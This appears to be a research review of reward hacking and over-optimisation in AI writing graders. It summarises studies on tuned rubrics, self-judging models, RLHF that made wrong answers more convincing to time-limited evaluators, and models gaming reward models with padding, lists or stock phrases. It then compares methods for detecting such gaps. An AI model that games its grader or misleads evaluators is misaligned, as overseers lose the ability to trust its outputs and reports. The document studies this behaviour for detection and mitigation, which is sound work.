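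The researchers first tested ordinary judges, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol as both writers and judges. They showed the judges a model's section and an expert's section, in both orders, and asked which was better. The judges chose the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing. When GPT-5.6 designed rubrics for scoring the sections instead, the model's section scored higher every time.

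Untuned rubrics tended to be checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A good abstract leaves most of these out, so a section that tried to include the whole paper scored higher than the one the expert wrote.

Li and colleagues tuned the rubrics indirectly, by tuning the *meta-prompt* that a language model follows to write a rubric for a particular paper. A judge uses that rubric to score both the expert's section and a model's, and the gap between the scores measures the meta-prompt's quality. Another language model reviews the gap and the cases where the expert lost, then rewrites the meta-prompt to widen the gap. It is instructed to do this for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", and a length limit stops it from simply adding more criteria.

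The first trial used 52 sections from 13 papers, with five papers held back for checking. On those five, the model scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the expert before the rubrics were tuned and 2.8 points lower afterwards. The tuned rubrics rewarded economy, careful selection and keeping to the purpose of the section. Over the whole process, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7, so about three-quarters of the change came from the model's lower scores.

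#### Training results

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on 2,244 sections. A much larger Qwen model applied the rubrics. After the first round, they tuned a second set of rubrics against the trained model and trained it again on both sets. They kept a third set for testing. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the training, judged the results on a scale that set the expert's score to 10.

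| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

In the first round, Qwen clearly over-optimised for the rubrics it trained on, gaining 2.9 points on them and nothing on the third set. Its score on the second set fell, but the drop probably overstates the damage because the researchers had tuned those rubrics to find this version's faults. Qwen improved more generally in the second round, gaining 1.2 points on the third set.

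Li and colleagues rank the writers by their lowest score on any set. The trained Qwen comes first with 9.6, compared with 9.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. On the third set, the only one not used to reward Qwen in training, the two tie, which is still a good result for a model of Qwen's size.

The team also trained Qwen to continue stories and to write Wikipedia sections, for one round each. Its story score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of every other model tested, but the rubrics used for scoring had also supplied the training reward. After one round of training on papers, Qwen's gain on its own rubrics had not carried over to the third set. On Wikipedia sections, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers suspect that the training judge was too weak for this task.

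#### What the human comparisons confirm

In a small blind test, the researchers used their own papers to compare sections by the trained and untrained Qwen. They preferred the trained version 16 times to 2. For stories, the result was 19 to 1. These margins are much too large to be luck, and few people are better placed to judge a section than the paper's authors. But the researchers had also designed the training and knew that it discouraged sections that read like miniature papers, so they could often have guessed which model had written which section.

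The comparisons confirm that training improved Qwen's writing, but they don't show that it came close to expert writing, because neither test included the human originals. The researchers also didn't show that people prefer the experts' sections to those by Claude and GPT-5.6, so some of the judges' choices that they count as failures may have been correct.

### Whether the tuned rubrics reward quality or authorship

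The tuning data records who wrote each section, but not which section is better. If a model wrote a clearer conclusion than the expert did, the procedure would still treat the lower score for the expert's conclusion as a mistake and change the rubric to correct it. The rubric could therefore end up rewarding whatever distinguishes human writing from model writing, whether or not it helps the reader.

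Li and colleagues offer one good piece of evidence against this. They applied the tuned rubrics to human papers of high, medium and low writing quality and compared each group with GPT-5.6. The best papers led by 1.39 points, the middle group by 0.95 and the weakest by 0.37. A rubric that detected only human authorship would give all three groups about the same lead. But even the weakest papers beat GPT-5.6, so either GPT-5.6 writes these sections worse than a weak academic does, or part of the lead is a reward for human authorship itself.

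The second set of rubrics is also evidence against a simple preference for human writing. The researchers had tuned it against the trained Qwen, and it put most other models above the experts, including GPT-5.6 at 11.5. It evidently detected the trained Qwen's faults rather than human writing in general. This narrower shortcut explains why the team had to keep tuning new rubrics.

Training on the rubrics did not bring the style of Qwen's stories closer to that of the human authors, which suggests that the rubrics did not reward sounding human. Qwen's sentences averaged 13 words before training and 27 afterwards, while the authors' averaged 17. It also went from using too few semicolons to using too many. When the researchers added a separate reward for matching the authors' statistics, Qwen's average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the rubrics had apparently neither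 rewarded nor penalized the long sentences.

The rubrics therefore probably measure some real quality along with the faults of particular models. A cleaner test would use pairs of human texts, such as an early draft and the published version, so that authorship gives no clue to which is better.

### Moral arguments judged by the model that wrote them

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas, without using expert texts. The same model judged the arguments. The researchers hoped that rewarding it for arguing well would also make it a better judge.

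The 156 dilemmas came from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. In each one, two duties conflict, and a logic program checked that no action could satisfy both. For each dilemma, the model had to argue from a given ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It wrote eight answers, then compared every pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

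To allow for ties, the researchers used an extension of the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\nu e^{s_j}}, \qquad \nu > 1.$$

If two answers are equally strong and $\nu$ is 2, each wins a third of the time and they tie the remaining third. The reward was the score $s_i$ minus a penalty for being longer than the other answers in the group.

#### Agreement with crowds and experts

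Before training, the researchers tested the judge on 15,000 pairs from IBM's crowd-rated arguments. It chose the same argument in both orders on about two-thirds of the pairs, and on those it picked the crowd's favourite 78.5% of the time. It therefore picked the crowd's favourite in both orders on only about 52% of all pairs.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues say their judge rates arguments like human annotators. Both do agree more with the crowd's scores when the gap between two arguments' scores is large, but the judge was less accurate. When the gap was small, it chose the higher-scoring argument 55% of the time, compared with 66% for the new annotators in IBM's own check. When the gap was largest, the figures were 93% and 100%. Both comparisons leave out pairs without a clear verdict.

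On the Dagstuhl arguments, a larger Gemma model agreed with each of the three experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The larger model wasn't used in the training, so this result doesn't show that the small model's rewards matched expert opinion.

#### How the judge changed with the writer

Because the writer and the judge were the same model, training changed both. After training, the judge gave no consistent preference on 47% of the IBM pairs, up from 33.5%. On pairs where the judge was consistent both before and after training, its accuracy barely changed, from 82.4% to 82.2%. But these are mostly the easier pairs, so the comparison leaves out many of the cases where the judge got worse.

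The model also used "must" and "should" more often after training, and "because" and "although" less. Of the features of its writing that changed consistently in training, "must" and "should" were most strongly associated with higher scores from the judge. Answers grew from 780 words to 1,078 despite the length penalty. The penalty compared each answer only with the others in its group of eight, so it had no effect when all eight grew together.

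#### Decisive but pliable

The researchers then tested the model on three outside benchmarks.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
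| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The word "decisive" in the paper's title refers to the first two rows, where the improvement is large. "Pliable", which refers to the next two, is a little strong. Training hardly affected how often the model sided with the narrator, so most of the pliability was there already. The rise in accepting the user's framing is small, and the evaluated model did its own scoring. Scoring by the larger Gemma model also showed a rise, but from 54% to 59%, so the two judges must be using different criteria for what counts as accepting a framing.

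The main conclusion is sound, because three of the measures don't use a judge. The model became more consistent, but it was no better at resisting the narrator and slightly worse at finding the moral of a fable. Two variants of the training, one with machine-written dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, gave the same general result. Putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt reduced order-dependent verdicts more than training did, to 2.1%, so this kind of consistency doesn't require better moral reasoning.

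No person rated the trained model's arguments. The arguments may have improved even though the model's judgement did not, or they may only have become more emphatic. Experts could settle this by comparing arguments from before and after training.

### Editing inappropriate arguments

Human ratings played a larger part in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth trained Llama 3.1 8B to edit online arguments that were abusive, unserious or hard to follow. The model was meant to make small corrections that the writer could accept one by one, such as changing "I AM an atheist" to "I am an atheist".

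Three classifiers check each edit. It has to keep the sentence's meaning, leave it at least as fluent and resemble the edits that people make. The program applies only the edits that pass all three checks, and a fourth classifier scores the whole argument for appropriateness. The reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{appropriateness score}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of edits that pass}),$$

except that the first half is zero if no edit passes. Suppose three of four edits pass and the corrected argument scores 0.6. The reward is then 0.3 + 0.375, or 0.675.

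A model could exploit this formula by making a single trivial edit that passes, which earns the whole second half. The trained model didn't do this. On 225 test arguments, it made 1,221 edits that passed, compared with 960 before training.

A version trained only on the appropriateness score shows why the checks are needed. The classifier accepted 90% of its revised arguments, but they had much less in common with the originals, and only 32% of its edits passed all three checks.

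#### One round against eleven

The researchers also fed the model its own output repeatedly, for eleven rounds in total. Three native English speakers then compared the overall quality of four versions of each of 100 arguments. Two versions came from the trained model, one after the first round and one after the eleventh. The other two came from the untrained Llama and an earlier system that rewrites whole arguments.

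| Measure | After 1 round | After 11 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments the classifier accepted as appropriate | 42% | 66% |
| Edits that passed all three checks | 67% | 38% |
| Similarity to the original argument (maximum 1) | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Times raters ranked the version first | 9% | 82% |

In Pan's essay loop, repeated revision eventually lowered human scores, but here people strongly preferred the most revised text. One likely reason is that Pan's team started with good application essays, while the comments revised here were rude or confused and had far more to fix.

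The ranking is better evidence that repeated rounds help than that training does, though Ziegenbein and colleagues present it as evidence that their approach works. After one round, the trained model's average rank was 2.37, modestly better than the untrained Llama's 2.65. The untrained model might have caught up over eleven rounds, but nobody tested this.

The arguments seem to have become more fluent over the eleven rounds, although the researchers report the opposite. They measured the fluency of whole arguments by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text better, and it fell from 38.5 to 26.6. The individual edits did become less fluent, with 76% passing the fluency check in the first round and only 45% in the last.

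The loss of similarity is more serious. The researchers describe a drift towards generic text at the expense of what the writer meant. Raters asked about overall quality could easily prefer a calm, tidy argument that no longer makes the writer's point. A better test for an editing tool would be to ask the original writers whether they would still put their names to the result.

### When human approval is the target

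A human rating can itself become a proxy score. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on what people approve of. People judged, within a time limit, answers the model gave before and after this training. The researchers compared these judgments with the known correct answers. After 150 hours of human evaluation, they concluded that the training had made wrong answers more convincing to these evaluators.

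If evaluators don't have time to check everything, answers that hide their errors get more approval than answers with visible errors, and training makes the misleading answers more common. This happened even though nobody had told the model to deceive anyone or designed the reward to encourage deception. Adding more raters under the same conditions wouldn't help, because they would tend to miss the same errors.

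A model trained to please ordinary users could get high ratings for advice that leaves them worse off. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues cite research published in 2026 in which a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to repair a conflict.

Using raters who can detect the errors that matter protects against this. An author reading a new introduction to their own paper will notice a false claim immediately, so the 16 to 2 result is more convincing than a result of that size would usually be. A hired rater comparing two polite versions of a stranger's argument has much less knowledge to check them against.

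## How a gap between score and quality is detected

A grader's scores can fail to match the quality of an essay or argument because the grader misjudges ordinary writing, or because someone has learned to write for a high score. The nine cases include both kinds of gap.

| Case | Grader | Reference judgement | Pressure on the score | Gap | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-rater | Weighted average of measured features | ETS readers | Invited writers, BABEL, coached candidates | 26 of 30 trick essays scored too high | Blind readings |
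| 2012 competition | Company and neural graders | State test readers | None at first; researchers later altered essays | Irrelevant additions did not lower scores | Controlled edits |
| Texas examination | Engine fitted to each question | Two readers per essay | Test preparation, extent unknown | Averages match, but third-grade zeros look doubtful | Random sample, rescoring requests |
| Rated arguments | BERT and LLM judges | Crowd workers or three experts | None | Crowd scores reflect relevance and persuasion more than logic | Expert ratings of 100 arguments |
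| Language models as essay graders | Prompted models | Teachers and trained raters | Mostly none | Average scores up to 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale | Several models scoring the same essays |
| Philosophical critiques | LLM judges | Mainly one expert | None | A critique that experts rated near 0 got 0.9 | Expert ratings |
| Reward models | Small models trained on preferences | A larger "gold" model | Best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning | Gold score rose, then fell | Gold scores at each stage |
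| Essay-editing loop | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | Three hired raters per essay | Five rounds of rewriting | GPT-3.5's scores rose while human scores fell | Blind ratings of every version |
| Training on a grader | Tuned rubrics, the writing model itself, classifiers | Other rubrics, authors, hired raters | Reinforcement learning | Gain of 2.9 points on the training rubrics, none on a third set | Rubrics kept out of training |

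### How the cases differ

In five of the nine cases, most of the texts came from people or models that were not trying to exploit the grader. A gap between score and quality in such texts is an error by the grader. Finding no gap is less reassuring than it seems. The Texas engine closely matched readers on a random sample, for example, but we can infer little from that about how it would score essays from well-coached students.

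Software can also make far more attempts to raise a score than a student can. A student gets few attempts and rarely sees how each change affects the result, so students mostly rely on tricks that coaches pass on. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short stories over 200 steps of 512 stories each, or about 100,000 scored attempts. At that scale, training can find scoring errors too rare for any student to come across.

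A fixed grader is easier to exploit than a changing one, because a trick that works once keeps working, but it is also easier to check. When the grader changes, a rise in scores may come from the texts or from the grader. Texas retrained its engine in the middle of a season, and in the moral-argument experiment the judge changed throughout training because the same model was also the writer. Sunkavalli recommends rescoring a fixed set of essays after every change, which shows whether the grader has become more lenient or more strict.

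The choice of reference limits which gaps anyone can find. Experts are more likely than crowd workers to notice a flaw, but they cost more, and their ratings may reflect one person's standards.

### Blind expert re-rating

The most direct check is to have experts score texts from before and after optimisation, in random order and without knowing which is which. The researcher then subtracts the experts' gain from the grader's gain for each text. A grader that is always two points harsher than the experts causes no false alarm, because the two points cancel out.

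The number of essays needed depends on the size of the gap, $\delta$, and on the standard deviation of these differences, $\sigma$. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, the usual formula gives

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{1.5^2}{0.5^2} \approx 71$$

for a gap of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of 1.5. A test of this size has a 5% chance of finding a gap where there is none and a 20% chance of missing a real gap of half a point. Each of the 71 essays has two versions, so the experts have 142 texts to read. At ten minutes each, that takes about 24 hours.

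Detecting a gap half as large, 0.25 points, takes four times as many essays (283) and four times as much reading time (about 94 hours). With the same standard deviation but only 23 essays, as in the essay-editing experiment, a gap would have to be about 0.9 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Having a second expert read every text reduces the noise, but spending those hours on new essays usually helps more, because a second opinion doesn't reduce the effect of real variation between essays.

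A gap between the gain in the model's scores and the gain in the experts' scores doesn't by itself show that quality fell, because random errors can also cause one. Comparing the experts' scores before and after shows whether quality declined.

Readers can reliably recognise a shortcut if they know what to look for. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers planted known biases in an LLM judge, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. Five of them labelled the shortcut as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 answers, without knowing which stage of training each answer came from. The average QWK between two labellers was 0.87. Their task was easier than that of an expert looking for an unknown fault, because they had a definition of each shortcut in front of them.

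Blinding also fails when the style reveals the source, as it often did with the machine-written philosophical critiques. Experts may share the grader's tastes, in which case both scores rise together. And a reader can't tell from an application essay alone whether an anecdote in it was invented.

### Held-out judges

Expert time is scarce, so many researchers use a *held-out judge*, a grader that isn't used to produce or select the texts it scores. They score a sample of texts with it at regular intervals and look for the point where its scores stop following the training reward.

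Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write stories, using a reward model trained on human preferences between stories. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and had fallen to 54.8 after 200 steps. When they trained a model to reply as a counsellor, the reward also kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark fell from 3.69 to 3.37. These falls are evidence of over-optimisation only to the extent that the benchmarks measure quality.

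A fall in the held-out score may not be real, so *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping training after two successive falls. This rule caught 99.3% of the runs that were exploiting the reward and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% and wrongly stopped 24.7%.

These rates come from simulated training curves, not from text. In the simulated bad runs, quality peaked and then declined, and the rule used a score that tracked quality except for random noise. This tests the arithmetic fairly, but a real held-out judge may reward the same padding as the grader, in which case its score wouldn't fall. The rule also needs frequent checks. When the simulated scores arrived only after every 30% of training, it acted so late that it saved less than 1% of the computing time.

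#### Shared errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

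Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree on their mistakes more often than chance. Whatever the reason for a shared mistake, a held-out judge won't catch it. Models from the same company shared more errors, but choosing a judge from another company did not guarantee different ones. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more errors, so the best model is not necessarily the best check.

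In the study's task closest to essay grading, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, and the remainders for two models from different companies correlated at about 0.65. This figure probably exaggerates the shared error, because the same human rating goes into both remainders and any noise in it makes them move together. If that noise were as large as each model's own error, the remainders for two models with unrelated errors would still correlate at 0.5.

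When models judge other models, errors they share inflate the scores. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

Shared training data can also link a judge to a grader. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used two held-out judges to check models trained to score well on reward models. One judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and the other was a prompted language model that had not seen this data. The prompted model detected more of the decline in quality.

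To be useful, a held-out judge therefore needs different weaknesses, but it can be the same model. In the essay-editing experiment, scores from a second copy of GPT-3.5 without the conversation history stayed close to the human scores. A judge stops being held out once developers use its scores to choose which version to keep.

### Ensembles and their disagreement

An *ensemble* is a group of graders that score the same text. If the graders make different errors, a text that exploits one grader's errors will usually get lower scores from the others. This disagreement is a sign that the high score may not reflect the text's quality.

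In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. One way to combine the scores is to take the lowest. Another is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average:

$$R = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}.$$

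Suppose five graders all give one essay an 8, and give a second essay scores of 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5. Both essays average 8. The second essay's scores have a variance of 6, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ its combined score is $8 - 0.5 \times 6 = 5$, while the first essay's is still 8.

The researchers mislabelled a quarter of the preferences to imitate human disagreement and picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. The gold model's score fell when they used the plain average, but not when they used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent a decline. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. The researchers again measured quality with a gold model, which may have shared faults with all five members of the ensemble.

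Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful result in the same year with real human preferences. They built 25 reward models for each task and size. Some differed from the start of pretraining, others only in the final training. The models in each set had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two that differed from the start of pretraining picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning went on, so growing disagreement indicates that the texts are becoming less like the reward models' training data.

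When a single reward model of the largest size picked the best of 64 summaries, its choice beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of differently pretrained models of that size raised the figure to 90%. But five shortcuts survived because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. In one task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. In another, summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. Far from their training data, the members can all be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement can then be mistaken for confidence.

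Later work has reduced the computing resources that ensembles need without removing this weakness. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three outputs in place of three networks, and again checked the result against a gold model. Agreement between LLM judges can also be weak evidence that they are right. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 looked for exploited shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and agreed on 93.6% of runs. On 23 runs where both gave the same verdict, mostly chosen for their difficulty, a human agreed with them on only 18. An alarm that depended on disagreement between the judges would have missed the other five, though the sample is small and the task is not scoring prose.

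### Controlled edits and swapped order

In a controlled edit, a tester changes one thing in a text and knows in advance which way the score should move. For example, repeating a paragraph should not raise the score, and deleting the only evidence for a claim should lower it. The tester makes the same edit to many essays and compares each score with that of the original essay, so differences between students don't affect the comparison.

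This test needs few essays and almost no expert time. If the score differences caused by an edit have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the sample-size formula shows that 49 essays are enough to detect an average change of 0.2 points. One expert should check a handful of the edited essays, because an edit can alter more than intended. For instance, replacing common words with rare ones may make a sentence wrong.

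The method exposed neural graders that gave credit for song lyrics and shuffled answers, but testers find only the faults they think of. The planted-bias experiments in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggest which faults to test for first. Self-praise, which was more common in bad answers than in good ones at the start of training, took at least 460 steps to become an established shortcut. Favoured words and friendly closing phrases, which were about equally common in both, took 68 to 116 steps. The pattern is tentative because there were only six such runs, but it suggests testing features that already accompany good work, such as length, before more unusual ones.

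Swapping the order of two texts is the simplest controlled edit for testing a pairwise judge. Eisenstein and colleagues ran their judge eight times in each order and took a majority vote. The share of verdicts that change with the order can be computed from the same runs and measures reliability, but it can't detect a judge that is consistently wrong.

### Regression of score on length

If a grader overvalues length, its ordinary scores show it. One test is to regress those scores on human scores and word count, and treat any remaining effect of length as bias. This test gives false positives when human scores are noisy.

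Suppose true scores correlate with length at 0.6, human scores have a reliability of 0.75, and a perfect grader outputs the true scores. If true scores and length are both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a regression of the grader's scores on human scores and length gives human scores a weight of 0.66 and length a weight of 0.21. The perfect grader appears to favour long essays because length helps predict the part of true quality that is hidden by noise in the human scores.

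A better test uses the disagreement as the outcome:

$$g - h = a + c\,L,$$

where $g$ is the grader's score, $h$ the human score and $L$ the length. For the perfect grader, $g-h$ is only the human rater's noise, which has nothing to do with length, so $c$ is 0. A positive $c$ means that the grader gives longer essays more credit than human raters do. The two sets of scores need a similar spread first, because a grader that bunches its scores will underrate the best essays, which are often long, and this can conceal a bias towards length.

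The calculation needs no new data if human scores already exist. It measures only how much more the grader favours length than the raters do, so it misses a preference that both share. It also doesn't show whether padding an essay would raise its score, which has to be tested with a controlled edit. Depending on the training goal, the preference can also be for shorter text. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained models for factual accuracy, the models' summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

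### Tracking how far the text has moved

A grader is least reliable on texts unlike those it learned from, so a testing programme can record the length, vocabulary and common phrases of the training essays, then watch for changes in new ones. These simple measures work whether students or software wrote the essays. KL divergence requires a language model's probabilities, so it can't track changes in students' writing.

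A sample of 200 answers is enough to detect an increase in lists like the one in the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues long before it reaches 50%. If 8% of ordinary answers are lists, the sample should contain about 16, and random variation would rarely take the number above 24. At 50%, there would be about 100.

Knowing what to count is harder. Baldo and colleagues found that, without penalties, almost all the stories contained "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. In the counselling task, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Few people would have thought to watch for either pattern. The researchers therefore had a language model examine 32 outputs every five steps, with labels showing which ones the reward made more likely, and describe any suspicious patterns. A second model then checked every output for these patterns,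 and each pattern it found lowered that output's reward.

With these penalties, the final score on the story benchmark was 60.5 instead of 54.8. This is good evidence that many of the patterns were harmful, or at least occurred alongside harmful ones. But a change in style can also be an improvement, as when students learn to answer objections, so the quality of the writing must be judged to tell whether a change is harmful.

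### Language models as detectors

A detector can also work from the texts alone, without a second score for quality. The planted-bias experiments compared two such methods on the six training runs in which a model had learned to exploit the judge. The models wrote prose answers to health questions and general instructions. Monitors that checked each sampled step separately missed three of the six runs. Agents detected all six by comparing early and late answers, forming a theory about what had changed, and then counting how often that change appeared.

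Identifying when exploitation began was harder. The best agent was off by an average of 20 steps and cost less than five cents per run, while one general-purpose agent placed the start 302 steps too early in one run. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate. Two other runs in the same experiments showed no exploitation and could have served as controls.

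*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested how well six inexpensive language models detect exploits in single responses and transcripts. The test used 5,021 examples from six public datasets, some of which contained no exploit. Accuracy ranged from 66% to 95% on the category closest to essay gaming, which covers padding, keyword stuffing and showy formatting. Across all categories, false-alarm rates ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. If about half of the examples were exploits, Gemini's overall accuracy of 93.4% implies that it missed about 11% of them.

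Even at Gemini's rates, a school that checked 10,000 essays, 100 of them written to game the grader, would correctly flag 89 and wrongly flag 218, so most of the accused students would be innocent. Detection might be less accurate on real essays, because many of the benchmark's prompts state the flawed scoring rule. One prompt asks for a recommendation letter and says that positive words will raise the score, so a detector can look for superlatives. Nobody has a full list of what an essay grader overvalues.

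Training a detector on known exploits is only a partial remedy. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. Training improved the model's results on five datasets, but on the one with the stated scoring rules, its chance of ranking an exploit above a clean answer fell from 87% to 73%.

### Which method would have caught which case

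The costs below are rough estimates that assume ten minutes of expert time per text and leave out the time needed to write a rubric or train the readers.

| Method | Gaps it would have caught | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled edits | E-rater's credit for repetition; neural graders' tolerance of irrelevant text | 2 hours to check a dozen edits |
| Swapped order | Declining consistency of the moral-argument judge | None |
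| Length regression | Contest graders' extra credit for length | None, as human scores exist |
| Rescoring a fixed set | Changes in severity between language model versions | None |
| Held-out judge | Falling quality under reward models; GPT-3.5's inflated scores; overfitting to the first rubrics | None, or 24 hours to confirm with 71 pairs |
| Ensemble disagreement | Falling quality under reward models, unless the members share the error | None |
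| Tracking changes in the text | Growing use of "must" and "should" in moral arguments | 1 hour to read examples |
| Blind re-rating of a random sample | A misplaced line between zero and one in Texas | 33 hours for 200 third-grade essays |
| Blind expert re-rating of chosen texts | Crowd favourites with weak logic; bad critiques that LLM judges rate highly | 12 hours for 71 texts |

The automatic methods would have caught most of the gaps that came from exploiting a grader, because exploitation usually changes something countable or makes two scores diverge. They would have helped little with the philosophical critiques. An expert could spot the error in the bad objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument in a few minutes, then create a controlled edit by writing the same objection against the right premise and the wrong one. Anyone could then test a new judge on the pair without an expert's help.

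Experts would have to read the most essays in the Texas case, because a slightly misplaced boundary between two scores produces no odd phrase or sudden divergence to detect. They could find mistakes quickly by starting with essays on which the engine and the two readers disagree, but they would still need a random sample to estimate how common mistakes are.
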